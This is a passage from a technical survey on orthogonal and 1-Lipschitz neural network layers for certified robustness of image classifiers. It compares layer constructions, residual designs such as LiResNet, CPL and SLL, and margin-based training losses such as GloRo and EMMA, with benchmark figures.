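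For overlapping windows, Trockman and Kolter used the Fourier transform, which writes a signal as a sum of waves. A convolution that wraps around at the edges never mixes waves of different frequencies. With one channel, it multiplies each wave by a single complex number. On a ring of four pixels, the kernel (2, 1) multiplies the constant wave by 3, the alternating wave by 1 and the two others by complex numbers of size √5. Dividing each of these numbers by its size makes the convolution preserve the Euclidean norm of every signal. In pixels, the new kernel is (0.947, 0.224, 0.053, −0.224), which covers all four pixels instead of the original two.

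With c channels, the convolution multiplies the channel values at each frequency by a c × c complex matrix, and the layer is orthogonal if every such matrix preserves length. Cayley, LOT and BRO layers apply their formulas to each matrix separately. They don't convert the resulting matrices back to a kernel, because it would be as large as the image. They transform each feature map (a layer's output, with its channels) to frequencies, multiply each frequency by its matrix, and transform the result back to pixels, in both training and testing.

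An s × s image has s² frequencies, but a symmetry of the Fourier transform means only about half need to be computed. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, count s × (⌊s/2⌋ + 1) matrices to invert for a layer that uses the Cayley formula, which is 544 complex matrices for a 32 × 32 image and 25,312 for a 224 × 224 one.

Other methods work directly with the kernel. SOC applies its series by convolving the input repeatedly with a kernel whose full matrix changes sign when transposed. AOL computes its column sums from the kernel convolved with itself. BCOP, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds the kernel from small orthogonal pieces. One kind of piece splits the channel vector at each position into two perpendicular parts and shifts one of them by a pixel, which preserves the total length. Chaining horizontal and vertical pieces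 with one ordinary orthogonal matrix gives an orthogonal kernel of any size, but this construction cannot produce every orthogonal convolution.

### What each layer adds to training

Prach and colleagues calculated how many multiplications and stored numbers each construction adds to a training step, and Lai and colleagues did the same for BRO. The table gives only the leading terms. In it, c is the number of channels, k the kernel width, s the width of the feature map, t the number of inner iterations, and κ a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the number of columns in V.

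| Layer | Multiplications to build the weights | Numbers stored to build them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | none | c²k² |
| AOL | c³k⁴ | 5c²k² |
| BCOP | c³kt + c³k³ | c²kt + c²k³ |
| SOC | c²k²t | c²k² |
| Cayley | s²c³ | 1.5s²c² |
| LOT | 4s²c³t | 4s²c²t |
| BRO | κs²c³ | 2s²c² |

The SOC row shows little computation because the layer does its extra work on the input. It convolves each feature map t times and stores every intermediate result, so it needs about t times the computation and memory of an ordinary convolution. The Cayley, LOT and BRO rows contain s², so building their weights takes more computation for larger images. A smaller batch does not reduce this work, since it happens once per batch.

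### Measured speed, memory and certified accuracy

Researchers who introduce a layer usually test it in their own architecture with their own training schedule. To remove most of these differences, Prach and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the same plain convolutional network, at four sizes from about 1.5 to 100 million parameters, and trained every network for the same time on one A100 GPU. For each combination of layer, size and dataset, they first tried 12 or 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay, depending on the dataset.

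The table shows the five layers without residual connections. The epoch figures are the number of passes through the CIFAR training data that the second-largest network, with about 25 million parameters, could complete in two hours. The accuracies are the best certified accuracies that any network size reached at radius 36/255 after 24 hours. Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, here with images cropped to 256 × 256 pixels.

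| Layer | CIFAR epochs in 2 hours | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 367 | 61.5% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | 94 | 61.5% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| SOC | 201 | 66.3% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
| Cayley | 70 | 61.1% | 19.5% | 75.8% |
| LOT | 11 | 64.6% | 21.9% | no result |

A layer's speed did not determine its accuracy. LOT was by far the slowest of the five and ranked first on Tiny-ImageNet, while AOL was the fastest and only average on CIFAR-10. Prach and colleagues think accuracy depends mainly on how easily a layer can represent the identity map, which returns its input unchanged. SOC represents it when its free weights are close to zero, and AOL and LOT start training near it, but BCOP and Cayley layers do neither. They did not test this explanation separately.

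The ranking of the layers changes with resolution. On Imagenette, the layers that build an explicit kernel (BCOP and AOL) overtook SOC, which has to convolve every large feature map several times. CPL, the residual layer, did best with 82.4%. A radius of 36/255 is also easier to certify on Imagenette, because it is a smaller change relative to an image with 64 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image.

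The 100-million-parameter LOT network did not fit into 80 GB of memory even for 32 × 32 images, because training has to store the intermediate matrices of all ten Newton rounds. Prach and colleagues made it fit by cutting the rounds to two, but its accuracy was then no longer comparable.

Lai and colleagues compared BRO with SOC and LOT in ten-layer networks on CIFAR-100. At the smallest width, BRO and SOC took about the same time per training epoch, and LOT took three times as long. At twice that width, LOT took nearly five times as long as BRO. At test time, BRO was six to eight times as fast as SOC, which cannot store its exponential in advance. The wider LOT networks ran out of memory on Tiny-ImageNet. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 36/255 differed much less. At the largest width, it was 36.7% for BRO, 36.1% for LOT and 35.5% for SOC.

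They also swapped layers inside the residual architecture of Hu and colleagues, training on extra synthetic images. To stay within memory, they had to cut the twelve convolutional layers to six for Cayley and Cholesky and to two for LOT. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, BRO certified 78.3% of the test images, SOC 78.2%, Cayley 77.7%, Cholesky 76.6% and LOT 76.4%. Non-orthogonal layers trained with a penalty reached 78.1%. BRO's 0.2-point advantage over these layers is small, at least in a network that already has residual connections. On ImageNet, replacing penalised layers with BRO layers raised certified accuracy from 37.1% to 37.6% at 36/255 and from 26.8% to 27.9% at 72/255.

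Boissin and colleagues make the strongest claim for fast orthogonal layers. They report that their adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) slows training by only about 10% compared with an unconstrained network in a realistic ImageNet setup. AOC extends BCOP to strided convolutions, which skip positions to shrink the feature map. Most earlier orthogonal layers imitate a stride of 2 by packing each 2 × 2 patch into four times as many channels. This makes the matrix to orthogonalize four times as wide, and because the work grows with the cube of the width, orthogonalization takes 64 times as long. AOC avoids this by combining a BCOP kernel with a second kernel whose windows do not overlap. Orthogonalizing the reshaped second kernel is enough to make its convolution orthogonal.

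The *Orthogonium* library includes this layer, and Boissin and colleagues report that its running time on ImageNet is at most 1.13 times that of an ordinary convolution, with 256 images per batch. The formulas for the number of operations make that plausible, because AOC builds its kernel once per batch with an amount of computation that does not depend on the image, while the computation for the convolution grows with the number of pixels and images. By the counts for BCOP with 256 channels, 3 × 3 kernels, three iterations and 256 images per batch, building the kernel takes about 6% as many multiplications as convolving 8 × 8 maps, but 0.5% as many for 28 × 28 maps. BCOP's slowness on CIFAR in the comparison above is therefore a poor predictor of its speed on ImageNet.

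Both figures come from the same group and measure time per training step. Boissin and colleagues say that training for certified robustness typically needs a longer schedule, so the whole run may take much more than 10% longer.

### Why the networks stayed small

The technical appendix lists the BCOP and Cayley networks at about 2 million parameters, the SOC networks at 21 to 24 million and LOT's at 27 million. The earliest networks had fewer than ten layers, and the later SOC and LOT networks had up to 25. Lai and colleagues give 21 million parameters for the Cayley network, perhaps because they count a wider version. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) describes the best reported Cayley model as having a width factor of 3, and tripling a network's width multiplies its parameters by about nine.

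Memory is part of the reason. For a layer with 128 channels and four bytes per stored number, the formulas above give about 100 MB to build the weights of a Cayley layer on 32 × 32 feature maps and 4.9 GB on 224 × 224 maps. LOT with ten rounds needs 2.7 GB and 130 GB, and the second is more than any single GPU in these experiments could hold. An AOL layer needs about 3 MB in both cases. Shrinking the feature maps early has limited benefit because networks usually double the channels whenever they halve the width. This leaves s²c² unchanged, so later layers need as much memory as the first.

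But compute cannot be the whole explanation. Penalties and AOL both needed manageable amounts of it, and a few networks were already large. Prach and Lampert's biggest AOL network had 136 million parameters, and the largest CPL network had 236 million. Their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 were 64.0% and 64.4%, no better than the 64.4% of the LOT network, which had 27 million parameters. At the larger radius of 108/255, the AOL network did much better than the LOT network, 49.0% against 37.3%, but its clean accuracy was five points lower.

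Depth did not help either. Hu and colleagues trained BCOP, SOC and Cayley networks of increasing depth on CIFAR-100 and found no gain in certified accuracy. Lai and colleagues saw the same with BRO. At their largest width, going from 5 to 20 layers changed certified accuracy at 36/255 from 36.2% to 36.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 28.3% to 28.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. Widening a ten-layer network from 32 to 64 channels helped more, raising certified accuracy at that radius from 35.4% to 36.7% on CIFAR-100.

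Vanishing gradients are an unlikely cause, since orthogonal layers and MinMax both preserve the gradient's length. A more likely cause is a decrease in the spread of the activations across a batch, meaning their average squared distance from the batch mean. The technical appendix proves that a 1-Lipschitz layer cannot increase this spread. Such a layer moves no activation further from the image of the old mean than it was from the old mean, and the average squared distance from the new activations to their own mean is no larger than to any other point. Prach and colleagues suspect that MinMax reduces the spread a little each time it follows a layer that is far from the identity. Over many layers these reductions add up, the class scores for different images become more alike, and the margins shrink.

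Researchers also kept reusing the same designs. Lai and colleagues describe LipConvNet as a standard lightweight architecture, widely used in papers on orthogonal layers, and they used it for their own comparison. It has five blocks that each halve the width of the feature map, so it reduces a 32-pixel CIFAR image to exactly one position. Deeper versions have more layers of the same kind after each halving. Meunier and colleagues compared their new residual layer with 10- and 20-layer SOC networks and with the published Cayley architecture, KW-Large.

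Reusing an architecture makes it easier to attribute a gain to the layer. It also led most papers to measure differences of a point or two between layers in networks already known not to benefit from more depth. Few examined whether a different architecture would benefit from it.

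## Residual connections and their bounds

Certified networks stopped improving after a few layers, but by then ordinary image classifiers had more than a hundred. The residual block, which He and colleagues introduced in 2016, made that depth trainable. It computes

r(x) = x + g(x)

The branch g is a small network, usually two or three convolutions with activations between them, and the x added to its output is the skip connection. The block only has to learn a correction to its input. If g is zero, the block returns its input unchanged, so adding blocks need not make the network worse.

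Skip connections also counter gradient attenuation by passing the gradient back at full length, alongside the part that goes through the branch.

Residual networks (ResNets) have higher clean accuracy than plain convolutional networks, but not higher certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues cite several papers in which fewer CIFAR-10 images were certified for ResNets than for plain networks, and they look for the cause in the Lipschitz bound on the residual block.

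### The bound 1 + K_g

If two inputs to a residual block are 1 apart, the skip connection passes on a difference of length 1, and the branch adds a difference of length at most K_g, its Lipschitz constant. The block's outputs are therefore at most 1 + K_g apart. This bound holds for any branch, and it is exact only if both differences point in the same direction.

Suppose that g in the residual block x + g(x) rotates its input by 90 degrees and halves its length. K_g is 0.5, so the bound 1 + K_g is 1.5. But the difference between two inputs is at right angles to the difference between their values under g, so by Pythagoras the block stretches distances by only √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.118. Twelve identical blocks stretch distances by 1.118¹², about 3.8, while the bound is 1.5¹², about 130, so a certificate based on the bound would have a radius 34 times too small. The bound of 1.5 for one block would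 be exact if g only halved its input, but three times the true constant of 0.5 if g returned minus half its input.

Hu and colleagues argue that the quarter turn is close to the usual case, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always almost at right angles. The argument is informal, since a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst direction, and neither that direction nor the trained weights need look random. Still, the bound for the whole network is exact only if the two differences line up in every block for the same perturbation, which is unlikely in a deep network. In an ordinary ResNet, K_g is usually a loose bound too, since it is the product of the norms of two or three convolutions with activations between them.

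Under GloRo training, a loose bound also makes the optimiser shrink the branches more than necessary. To keep the bound for 12 blocks at 2, each block needs a K_g of at most 0.06. If the branches were scaled quarter turns, a K_g of 0.35 would keep the true constant at 2, so the branches could be about six times as strong.

### A branch without an activation

Hu and colleagues shortened the branch to one convolution and removed its activation. The block becomes

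r(x) = x + Conv(x)

and the architecture built from it is LiResNet, short for Linear ResNet. Both parts of the sum are linear, so the sum is a single linear map, and its norm can replace 1 + K_g.

The norm of a residual block x + Conv(x) can be computed by writing the block as a single convolution. The identity map is a convolution whose kernel Δ has a 1 at its centre from each channel to itself and zeros elsewhere, so if Conv has kernel W, the block has kernel W + Δ. For example, with one channel in one dimension, W = (0.2, −0.5, 0.2) and Δ = (0, 1, 0) give W + Δ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.2). On a ring of four pixels, W has norm 0.9, reached on the alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1), so the triangle inequality bounds the block's norm by 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The merged kernel multiplies that signal by only 0.1, and the block's actual norm is 0.9, reached on the constant signal.

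Power iteration then runs on the merged kernel W + Δ. This takes the same amount of computation as for a plain convolution with kernel W, because the two kernels have the same size.

A stack of these blocks alone would be linear, so Hu and colleagues put a MinMax activation after each one. The bound for the stack is then the product of the norms of the merged layers, and it is no looser than in a plain network.

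The block that they trained also scales its branch:

r(x) = x + (1/√L) · β · Conv(x)

Here L is the number of blocks and β holds one learned multiplier per channel. Both factors are linear, so they can be included in the merged kernel. Hu and colleagues took them from work on residual networks without normalisation layers. The factor 1/√L limits how much the signal grows through the network. If each branch returned a vector as long as its input and at right angles to it, each block without this factor would multiply the length of its input by √2, and 12 blocks would multiply it by 64. With the factor, 12 blocks would multiply it by about 1.6.

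A skip connection needs an output of the same shape as the input, so all the residual blocks keep the map size and the number of channels. Before the blocks, one convolution turns an image from any of the four datasets into a 16 × 16 feature map (for ImageNet, by cutting it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels). Two further layers shrink the blocks' output before the final classifier. Unlike in LipConvNet, the number of blocks does not depend on the image size.

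### Whether this is only a convolution

A trained LiResNet is a plain convolutional network in another notation, because W + Δ is an ordinary kernel. Conversely, setting W = V − Δ puts any plain kernel V into residual form. Both kinds of network can therefore represent the same functions and get the same certificates.

Hu and colleagues reply that the skip connection changes how the network trains. They point out that a convolution is mathematically a dense layer with many shared or zero weights, yet trains very differently from one. They argue that the skip connection acts as a similar kind of regularisation and helps gradients pass through deep networks. They also address the concern that single-layer branches make the network less expressive. For a fixed total number of layers, a plain network puts all of them in one block, while LiResNet puts one in each block. Ordinary ResNets fall in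 between, so they already give up some freedom this way and make up for it with depth.

The appeal to gradients needs some care because Δ is constant, so the gradient with respect to W is the same as the gradient with respect to the merged kernel. If a plain network started from the same merged kernels, and neither version had a scaling factor or a penalty on the size of its weights, gradient descent would update both identically. The advantage must come from where training starts and how far each step goes. The factor 1/√L makes each update to the merged kernel smaller. Small starting values for W put a LiResNet block near the identity, while a plain convolution with small random weights starts near zero. This difference in starting point fits the suspicion of Prach and colleagues that a layer does well if it can easily represent the identity. Hu and colleagues did not train a plain network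 from an identity start, which would have isolated the effect of the starting point.

### Depth tests

The experiment compared three kinds of block in otherwise identical networks with 256 channels. The plain block was a 3 × 3 convolution, and the ordinary residual block had two convolutions with a MinMax between them. All networks used GloRo training and the EMMA loss, which increases the margin over every rival class at once. The table shows certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

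| Dataset | Blocks | Plain convolution | Ordinary residual | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5% | 33.5% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 35.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | did not converge | 33.6% | 38.0% |

With six blocks, the plain network was close to LiResNet and well ahead of the ordinary residual network, which had twice as many convolutions per block. At that depth, a tight bound helped more than a skip connection. With 12 blocks, the plain network lost almost five points on CIFAR-10, and its clean accuracy fell from 77.9% to 72.5%, so it was becoming hard to train.

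The ordinary residual networks trained without trouble at every depth but did not benefit from added depth. Their multipliers β started at zero, which worked best for them, so every block began as an exact identity. Starting from the identity is therefore not enough to produce LiResNet's results. The added depth probably did not help because the loose bound kept the branches too weak, but Hu and colleagues did not measure this.

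Linear branches also helped in a network that mixes information between image patches with learned matrices. Replacing its ordinary feed-forward branches with linear ones raised certified accuracy from 62.6% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.7% to 36.5% on CIFAR-100.

LiResNet's own gains from depth were modest. Hu and colleagues continued to 36 blocks:

| Blocks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
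|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65.5% | 37.2% | 29.8% |
| 12 | 66.3% | 37.8% | 30.3% |
| 18 | 66.6% | 38.0% | 30.6% |
| 24 | 66.8% | 38.2% | 30.7% |
| 30 | 66.9% | 38.4% | 30.6% |
| 36 | 66.9% | 38.3% | 30.4% |

Increasing the number of blocks sixfold added 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, and more than half of that gain came between 6 and 12 blocks. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy peaked at 24 blocks. Linear branches made deep certified networks trainable, but the extra depth did not raise certified accuracy much.

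### Nonlinear branches with a constant of 1

The other way to avoid the 1 + K_g bound is to keep the activation in the branch and design the branch to always counteract the skip connection. The convex potential layer (CPL) from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* does this with a step of gradient descent.

Imagine two balls in a smooth convex bowl, each taking a short step straight downhill. They cannot end up further apart than they started, provided the steps are not so long that they overshoot. In symbols, let φ be a convex function whose gradient changes at most S times as fast as its input. For two points that differ by d, let p be the difference between their gradients. Convexity and the limit S together imply that d · p is at least ‖p‖²/S. After a step of size h, the squared distance between the points is

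‖d − hp‖² = ‖d‖² − 2h(d · p) + h²‖p‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − h(2/S − h)‖p‖²

If φ is convex and its gradient has Lipschitz constant S, then the residual block that maps x to x − h∇φ(x) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for any h between 0 and 2/S.

To turn it into a layer, Meunier and colleagues chose a φ whose gradient is a small network. For each row w of a matrix W, φ adds up ½ · ReLU(w · x + b)². The gradient of this sum is Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b). It changes at most ‖W‖² times as fast as x, because W and Wᵀ each stretch by at most ‖W‖ and ReLU does not stretch at all. The longest safe step is therefore 2/‖W‖², which gives the layer

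x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, the residual block is x − 2 · ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The branch −2 · ReLU(x) has a constant of 2, so the easy bound for the block is 1 + 2 = 3. For 12 such blocks in sequence, the easy bound is 3¹² = 531,441, while the true constant is still 1.

With two inputs and the single row (−1, 1)/√2, the layer maps (1, 3) to (3, 1) and leaves (3, 1) unchanged. This is MinMax, so the usual sorting activation is a residual ReLU layer of this kind.

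Meunier and colleagues treat a residual network as a continuous-time process computed in discrete steps. In the quarter-turn block, the branch turns its input by 90 degrees, which describes motion in a circle and preserves distances. A single straight step leaves the circle along the tangent, which produces the factor of 1.118. The Cayley and SOC layers avoid this by replacing the straight step with a rotation.

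CPL takes little computation to build because it needs only a power-iteration estimate of ‖W‖. Meunier and colleagues run 100 iterations before certifying. They trained networks with up to 1,000 layers without normalisation or gradient clipping, but the gains from size were limited. Going from 20 convolutional layers to 120, with more channels and more dense layers, raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 62.3% to 64.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 29.9% to 33.4% on CIFAR-100, and each epoch took more than seven times as long.

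The layer can lose information. If all units are on, it scales the input along each singular direction of W by 1 − 2s², where s is that direction's singular value as a fraction of the largest one. It preserves length where s is 0 or 1, but erases the direction at s ≈ 0.71. Only a W whose nonzero singular values are all equal avoids this shrinkage. Meunier and colleagues suspect that their networks' true Lipschitz constants are below 1 for this reason, which would make the certified radii too small. They cite attacks on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.8, under which a small CPL network was over 10 percentage points more accurate than a 10-layer SOC network. The attack used only ten steps, so a stronger one might narrow the gap.

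### A separate scale for each unit

CPL divides every unit's contribution by the same number, ‖W‖². If W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), that number is 1. The first unit, when it is on, flips the sign of the first coordinate, but the second merely multiplies its coordinate by 0.98. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, give each unit a divisor of its own:

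x − 2Wᵀ T⁻¹ ReLU(Wx + b)

T is a diagonal matrix of the divisors. The layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 whenever T − WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. In the example, the divisors 1 and 0.01 satisfy this condition, and with them the second unit also flips its coordinate.

The proof needs one fact about ReLU, that its output never moves against its input or further than its input. Let d be the difference between two inputs to the layer, u = Wd the difference between the inputs to the ReLUs, and s the difference between their outputs. The fact says that sᵢ² ≤ sᵢuᵢ for every unit. The squared distance between the layer's outputs is

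‖d‖² − 4 Σ sᵢuᵢ/Tᵢ + 4‖WᵀT⁻¹s‖²

The middle term subtracts at least 4 Σ sᵢ²/Tᵢ, and the condition on T ensures that the last term adds no more than that, so the total is at most ‖d‖². Setting every Tᵢ to ‖W‖² gives CPL again. The proof treats each unit separately, so it does not extend to sorting activations inside the branch.

Their SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) computes the divisors as

Tᵢ = Σⱼ |wᵢ · wⱼ| · qⱼ/qᵢ

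where wᵢ is row i of W and the q's are positive numbers that training adjusts. If all the q's are equal, these are the sums that AOL uses. For the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), they are 2 and 3. Making q₂ twice as large as q₁ changes them to 3 and 2.5, which weakens the first unit and strengthens the second. The layer needs no power iteration, and the largest SLL network took 105 seconds per CIFAR-10 epoch, compared with 163 for a CPL network of the same size.

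The first published accuracies were too high because of a programming error. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 0.000001 to qᵢ in the denominator, which makes the divisor too small when qᵢ is tiny. For a single unit with w = 1 and q = 0.000001, the divisor is half what it should be, so the layer becomes x − 4 · ReLU(x), which has slope −3. Kai Hu, first author on the LiResNet paper, found the error, and Araujo and colleagues published corrected results in October 2023. For the largest network on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 65.8% to 64.8% at 36/255, from 51.3% to 47.1% at 108/255 and from 27.3% to 20.6% at radius 1. At 72/255 and 108/255, the older AOL network has higher certified accuracy than the corrected SLL. The LiResNet paper's comparison still lists 65.8%. The erratum has no new figure for Tiny-ImageNet.

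### SLL in the LiResNet layout

The largest SLL network has 236 million parameters, many of them in 15 wide dense layers, so comparing it with LiResNet mixes the effects of block type and network size. Hu and colleagues therefore put SLL layers into their LiResNet layout, with 12 blocks and 512 channels. This network certified 59.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 30.2% of CIFAR-100 images. With LiResNet blocks, the same layout has 49 million parameters and certified 66.9% and 38.3%. They concluded that SLL's published results come mainly from the number of parameters.

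The gap is large, but the test only partly supports that conclusion. The researchers who ran it had designed the competing block, and they report the test in a footnote without describing how they tuned the SLL version. Araujo and colleagues had trained SLL with a different loss and a learning rate ten times as high. Their smallest network, with 41 million parameters, certified 62.8% of CIFAR-10 after the correction, three points more than SLL did in the LiResNet layout. Size alone therefore cannot explain the difference, and some of the shortfall probably comes from a layout and training recipe that suit LiResNet better.

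A third group's evidence is more favourable to nonlinear branches. Brau and colleagues cite the comparison by Prach and colleagues as showing that the residual term in CPL and SLL improves results. That comparison did not include LiResNet, so both findings could hold if CPL and SLL do well among layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a linear branch trained with GloRo does even better.

### What residual ReLU networks can represent

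Meunier and colleagues did not know which 1-Lipschitz functions their layers could approximate. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* answers this question for functions with a single output. It covers networks that apply a linear map, which may widen the input, followed by any number of steps of the form x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and τ between 0 and 2, and then output one number.

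The proof constructs the approximating network from linear functions with slope at most 1. Any continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces is a maximum of minimums of linear functions, and a residual step can compute a maximum and a minimum at once, as in the example that maps (1, 3) to (3, 1). Such piecewise linear functions can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set as closely as desired.

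The theorem requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but does not limit the norm of the first linear map. Published networks of this type limit that norm to 1, so the theorem does not show that they are still universal approximators. Murari and colleagues suggest leaving the first map unconstrained and penalising steep gradients during training, but a penalty on sampled points does not guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so it cannot support a certificate.

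Murari and colleagues close this gap with a theorem about networks three units wider than the input, in which every part has an explicit constraint. The network carries a copy of the input through all its layers and uses the three extra values as working memory. It computes one linear piece at a time from the copy and keeps a running maximum. For a cropped ImageNet photograph, the width is 150,531. The number of layers grows with the number of pieces and has no limit, so the theorem does not show that a network of practical depth would be enough. For several outputs, they prove only that a network can come close to the target function, without guaranteeing that the network is 1-Lipschitz.

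### Longer branches

In CPL and SLL, the branch has one hidden layer, and its output matrix must be the transpose of its input matrix, up to scaling. An ordinary ResNet block has more layers with independent weights. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) derives a construction for branches with any number of layers.

One way to bound a residual block is to build a symmetric matrix that combines the limits on all its activations with the requirement that its output changes by at most a chosen multiple of the change in its input. The residual block meets this requirement if the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Factoring the matrix into LDLᵀ, where L is triangular and D is zero except for blocks along its diagonal, splits this check into smaller ones. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), the diagonal entries of D are a and c − b²/a, and the condition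 holds if both are positive. In the full construction, each block of D limits one weight matrix, given the earlier ones, and a formula computes weights within that limit from free parameters. This bounds the entire residual block at once instead of multiplying the norms of its layers.

With an exact identity skip and a Lipschitz limit of 1, the first block of D is zero, and the matrix condition then allows a branch with two or more layers only if the branch contributes nothing. Juston and colleagues instead use a learned matrix as the skip, with a norm always strictly below the limit. This skip shrinks whatever passes through it at least slightly, so a deep stack could again lose some of its gradient.

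Juston and colleagues tested the construction on 121 small tabular classification datasets from the UCI repository. The networks had four hidden layers, at most about 1.1 million parameters, and no more than 262 inputs. The residual version certified more test points than SLL at every radius, but fewer than Sandwich layers, Wang and Manchester's construction, which also builds the activation into the layer. At a radius of 72/255, the averages were 52.9% for the residual version and 55.9% for Sandwich layers. Juston and colleagues outline how to extend the method to convolutions through the Fourier transform, but they report no experiments on images, so its value for ImageNet-sized residual networks is unknown.

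## Training for wide margins: losses, capacity and data

A network with narrow margins has small certified radii even when its Lipschitz bound is tight. Margin width depends first on the training loss, then on the network's size and its training images.

### Why cross-entropy leaves margins small

Image classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss. Softmax first turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. The loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. With two classes and a margin M, the loss is log(1 + e^(−M)), which falls towards zero as the margin grows.

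In an unconstrained network, the easiest way to widen the margin is to multiply all the scores by a constant, but this leaves the certified radius unchanged.

Capping the Lipschitz constant at 1 removes this shortcut but does not by itself produce large radii. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, point out that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same predictions and robustness. For an ordinary network, the resulting certificates are valid but tiny. The cap hardly restricts which predictions a network can make, as they showed by training a 1-Lipschitz network to fit 99.96% of random labels on CIFAR-100 images.

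The margins a network learns depend heavily on the factor τ by which the loss multiplies the scores before the softmax. With two classes and τ = 100, a margin of 0.05 already brings the loss down to 0.007, so widening it further barely reduces the loss. That margin gives a radius of 0.035, a quarter of the usual 36/255. With τ = 1, the loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero and still 0.51 at a margin of 0.4. The loss is almost linear over this range, so widening an already wide margin reduces it nearly as much as correcting a wrong prediction. Béthune and colleagues prove that as τ approaches zero, the best 1-Lipschitz function is the one with the largest average margin, counting wrong predictions as negative, though on some data its accuracy is close to chance.

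The default setting of τ = 1 has been blamed for part of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks. With a well-chosen loss setting, a small convolutional 1-Lipschitz network reached a clean accuracy of 88.2% on CIFAR-10. Training with a factor τ is equivalent to training a network whose Lipschitz constant may be as large as τ, so *LiST* (2026) drops the factor and tunes the Lipschitz constant directly.

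Many losses for 1-Lipschitz networks also subtract a fixed offset from the true class's score before the softmax, so the loss is low only when that score exceeds the others by more than the offset. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses an offset of 0.25, slightly more than the margin of 0.20 that a 1-Lipschitz network needs for certification at radius 36/255.

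### GloRo and the "not certified" class

The GloRo loss of Leino and colleagues makes certification part of the classification task. It adds an artificial class, written ⊥, that stands for "not certified". If the network predicts class j, the score of ⊥ is

f_⊥(x) = the largest value of f_i(x) + ε · K_ji over all rivals i

where f_i(x) is the score of class i and K_ji bounds how fast the lead of j over i can change. If the score of j is higher than f_⊥, no perturbation of size ε can let a rival overtake it. Otherwise the network's output is ⊥. Since ⊥ is never the correct label, ordinary cross-entropy over the enlarged set of classes penalises uncertified predictions along with wrong ones.

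Suppose the true class has a score of 1.0 and its two rivals have scores of 0.9 and 0.5, with K = 1 for both rivals and ε = 0.3. The score of ⊥ is the larger of 1.2 and 0.8, so the output is ⊥ even though the true class outscores both rivals. The loss over the three classes and ⊥ is 1.32.

The bound K_ji is part of the loss, so the gradient reaches the spectral norm of every layer. The optimiser can reduce the loss by raising the true score, lowering the nearest rival's score or lowering K_ji. Scaling up all the scores no longer helps an uncertified image, because it increases ⊥'s lead over the other classes.

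Leino and colleagues certified more images with a second version of the loss. It adds ordinary cross-entropy, computed without ⊥, to a penalty for the difference between the probabilities with and without ⊥. A weight λ on the penalty controls the emphasis on robustness. They adapted this loss from TRADES, a form of adversarial training that measures the penalty on an attacked image instead of computing it from a Lipschitz bound.

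### EMMA and the other rivals

The score of ⊥ depends on only one rival at a time. In the example, the loss pushes the rival at 0.9 down with a gradient of 0.57 and the rival at 0.5 with a gradient of only 0.16, so the second rival may become the nearest in a later step.

Hu and colleagues recorded the runner-up class for each training image in every epoch. During the first 100 epochs, it changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and for about 10% on CIFAR-10. With many classes, a gain against one rival class may therefore disappear in the next epoch as training shifts to another.

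Their loss, Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), handicaps the true class against every rival at once. For an image with true class y, it first computes the radius at which the network currently holds off each rival:

κ_i = (f_y − f_i) / K_yi

It then replaces κ_i with 0 if it is negative and with ε if it is larger than ε. Calling the result r_i, the loss is

−log [ exp(f_y) / ( exp(f_y) + Σ exp(f_i + r_i · K_yi) ) ]

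where the sum runs over all rivals.

In the example, the current radii are 0.1 against the first rival and 0.5 against the second. The loss uses radii of 0.1 and 0.3, which raises the rivals' scores to 1.0 and 0.8. The loss is 1.04, and its gradients on the two rivals' scores are 0.35 and 0.29, so it pushes both down with similar strength.

The first rival's adjusted score exactly equals the true class's score, as does that of any rival whose current radius is between 0 and ε. If the gradient also flowed through r_i, the rival's own score would cancel out and the loss would no longer push it down. The optimiser therefore holds r_i constant during each step and recomputes it in the next. For a rival that scores higher than the true class, r_i is zero and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Training therefore corrects the prediction first, then widens the margin in small steps until the radius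 reaches ε.

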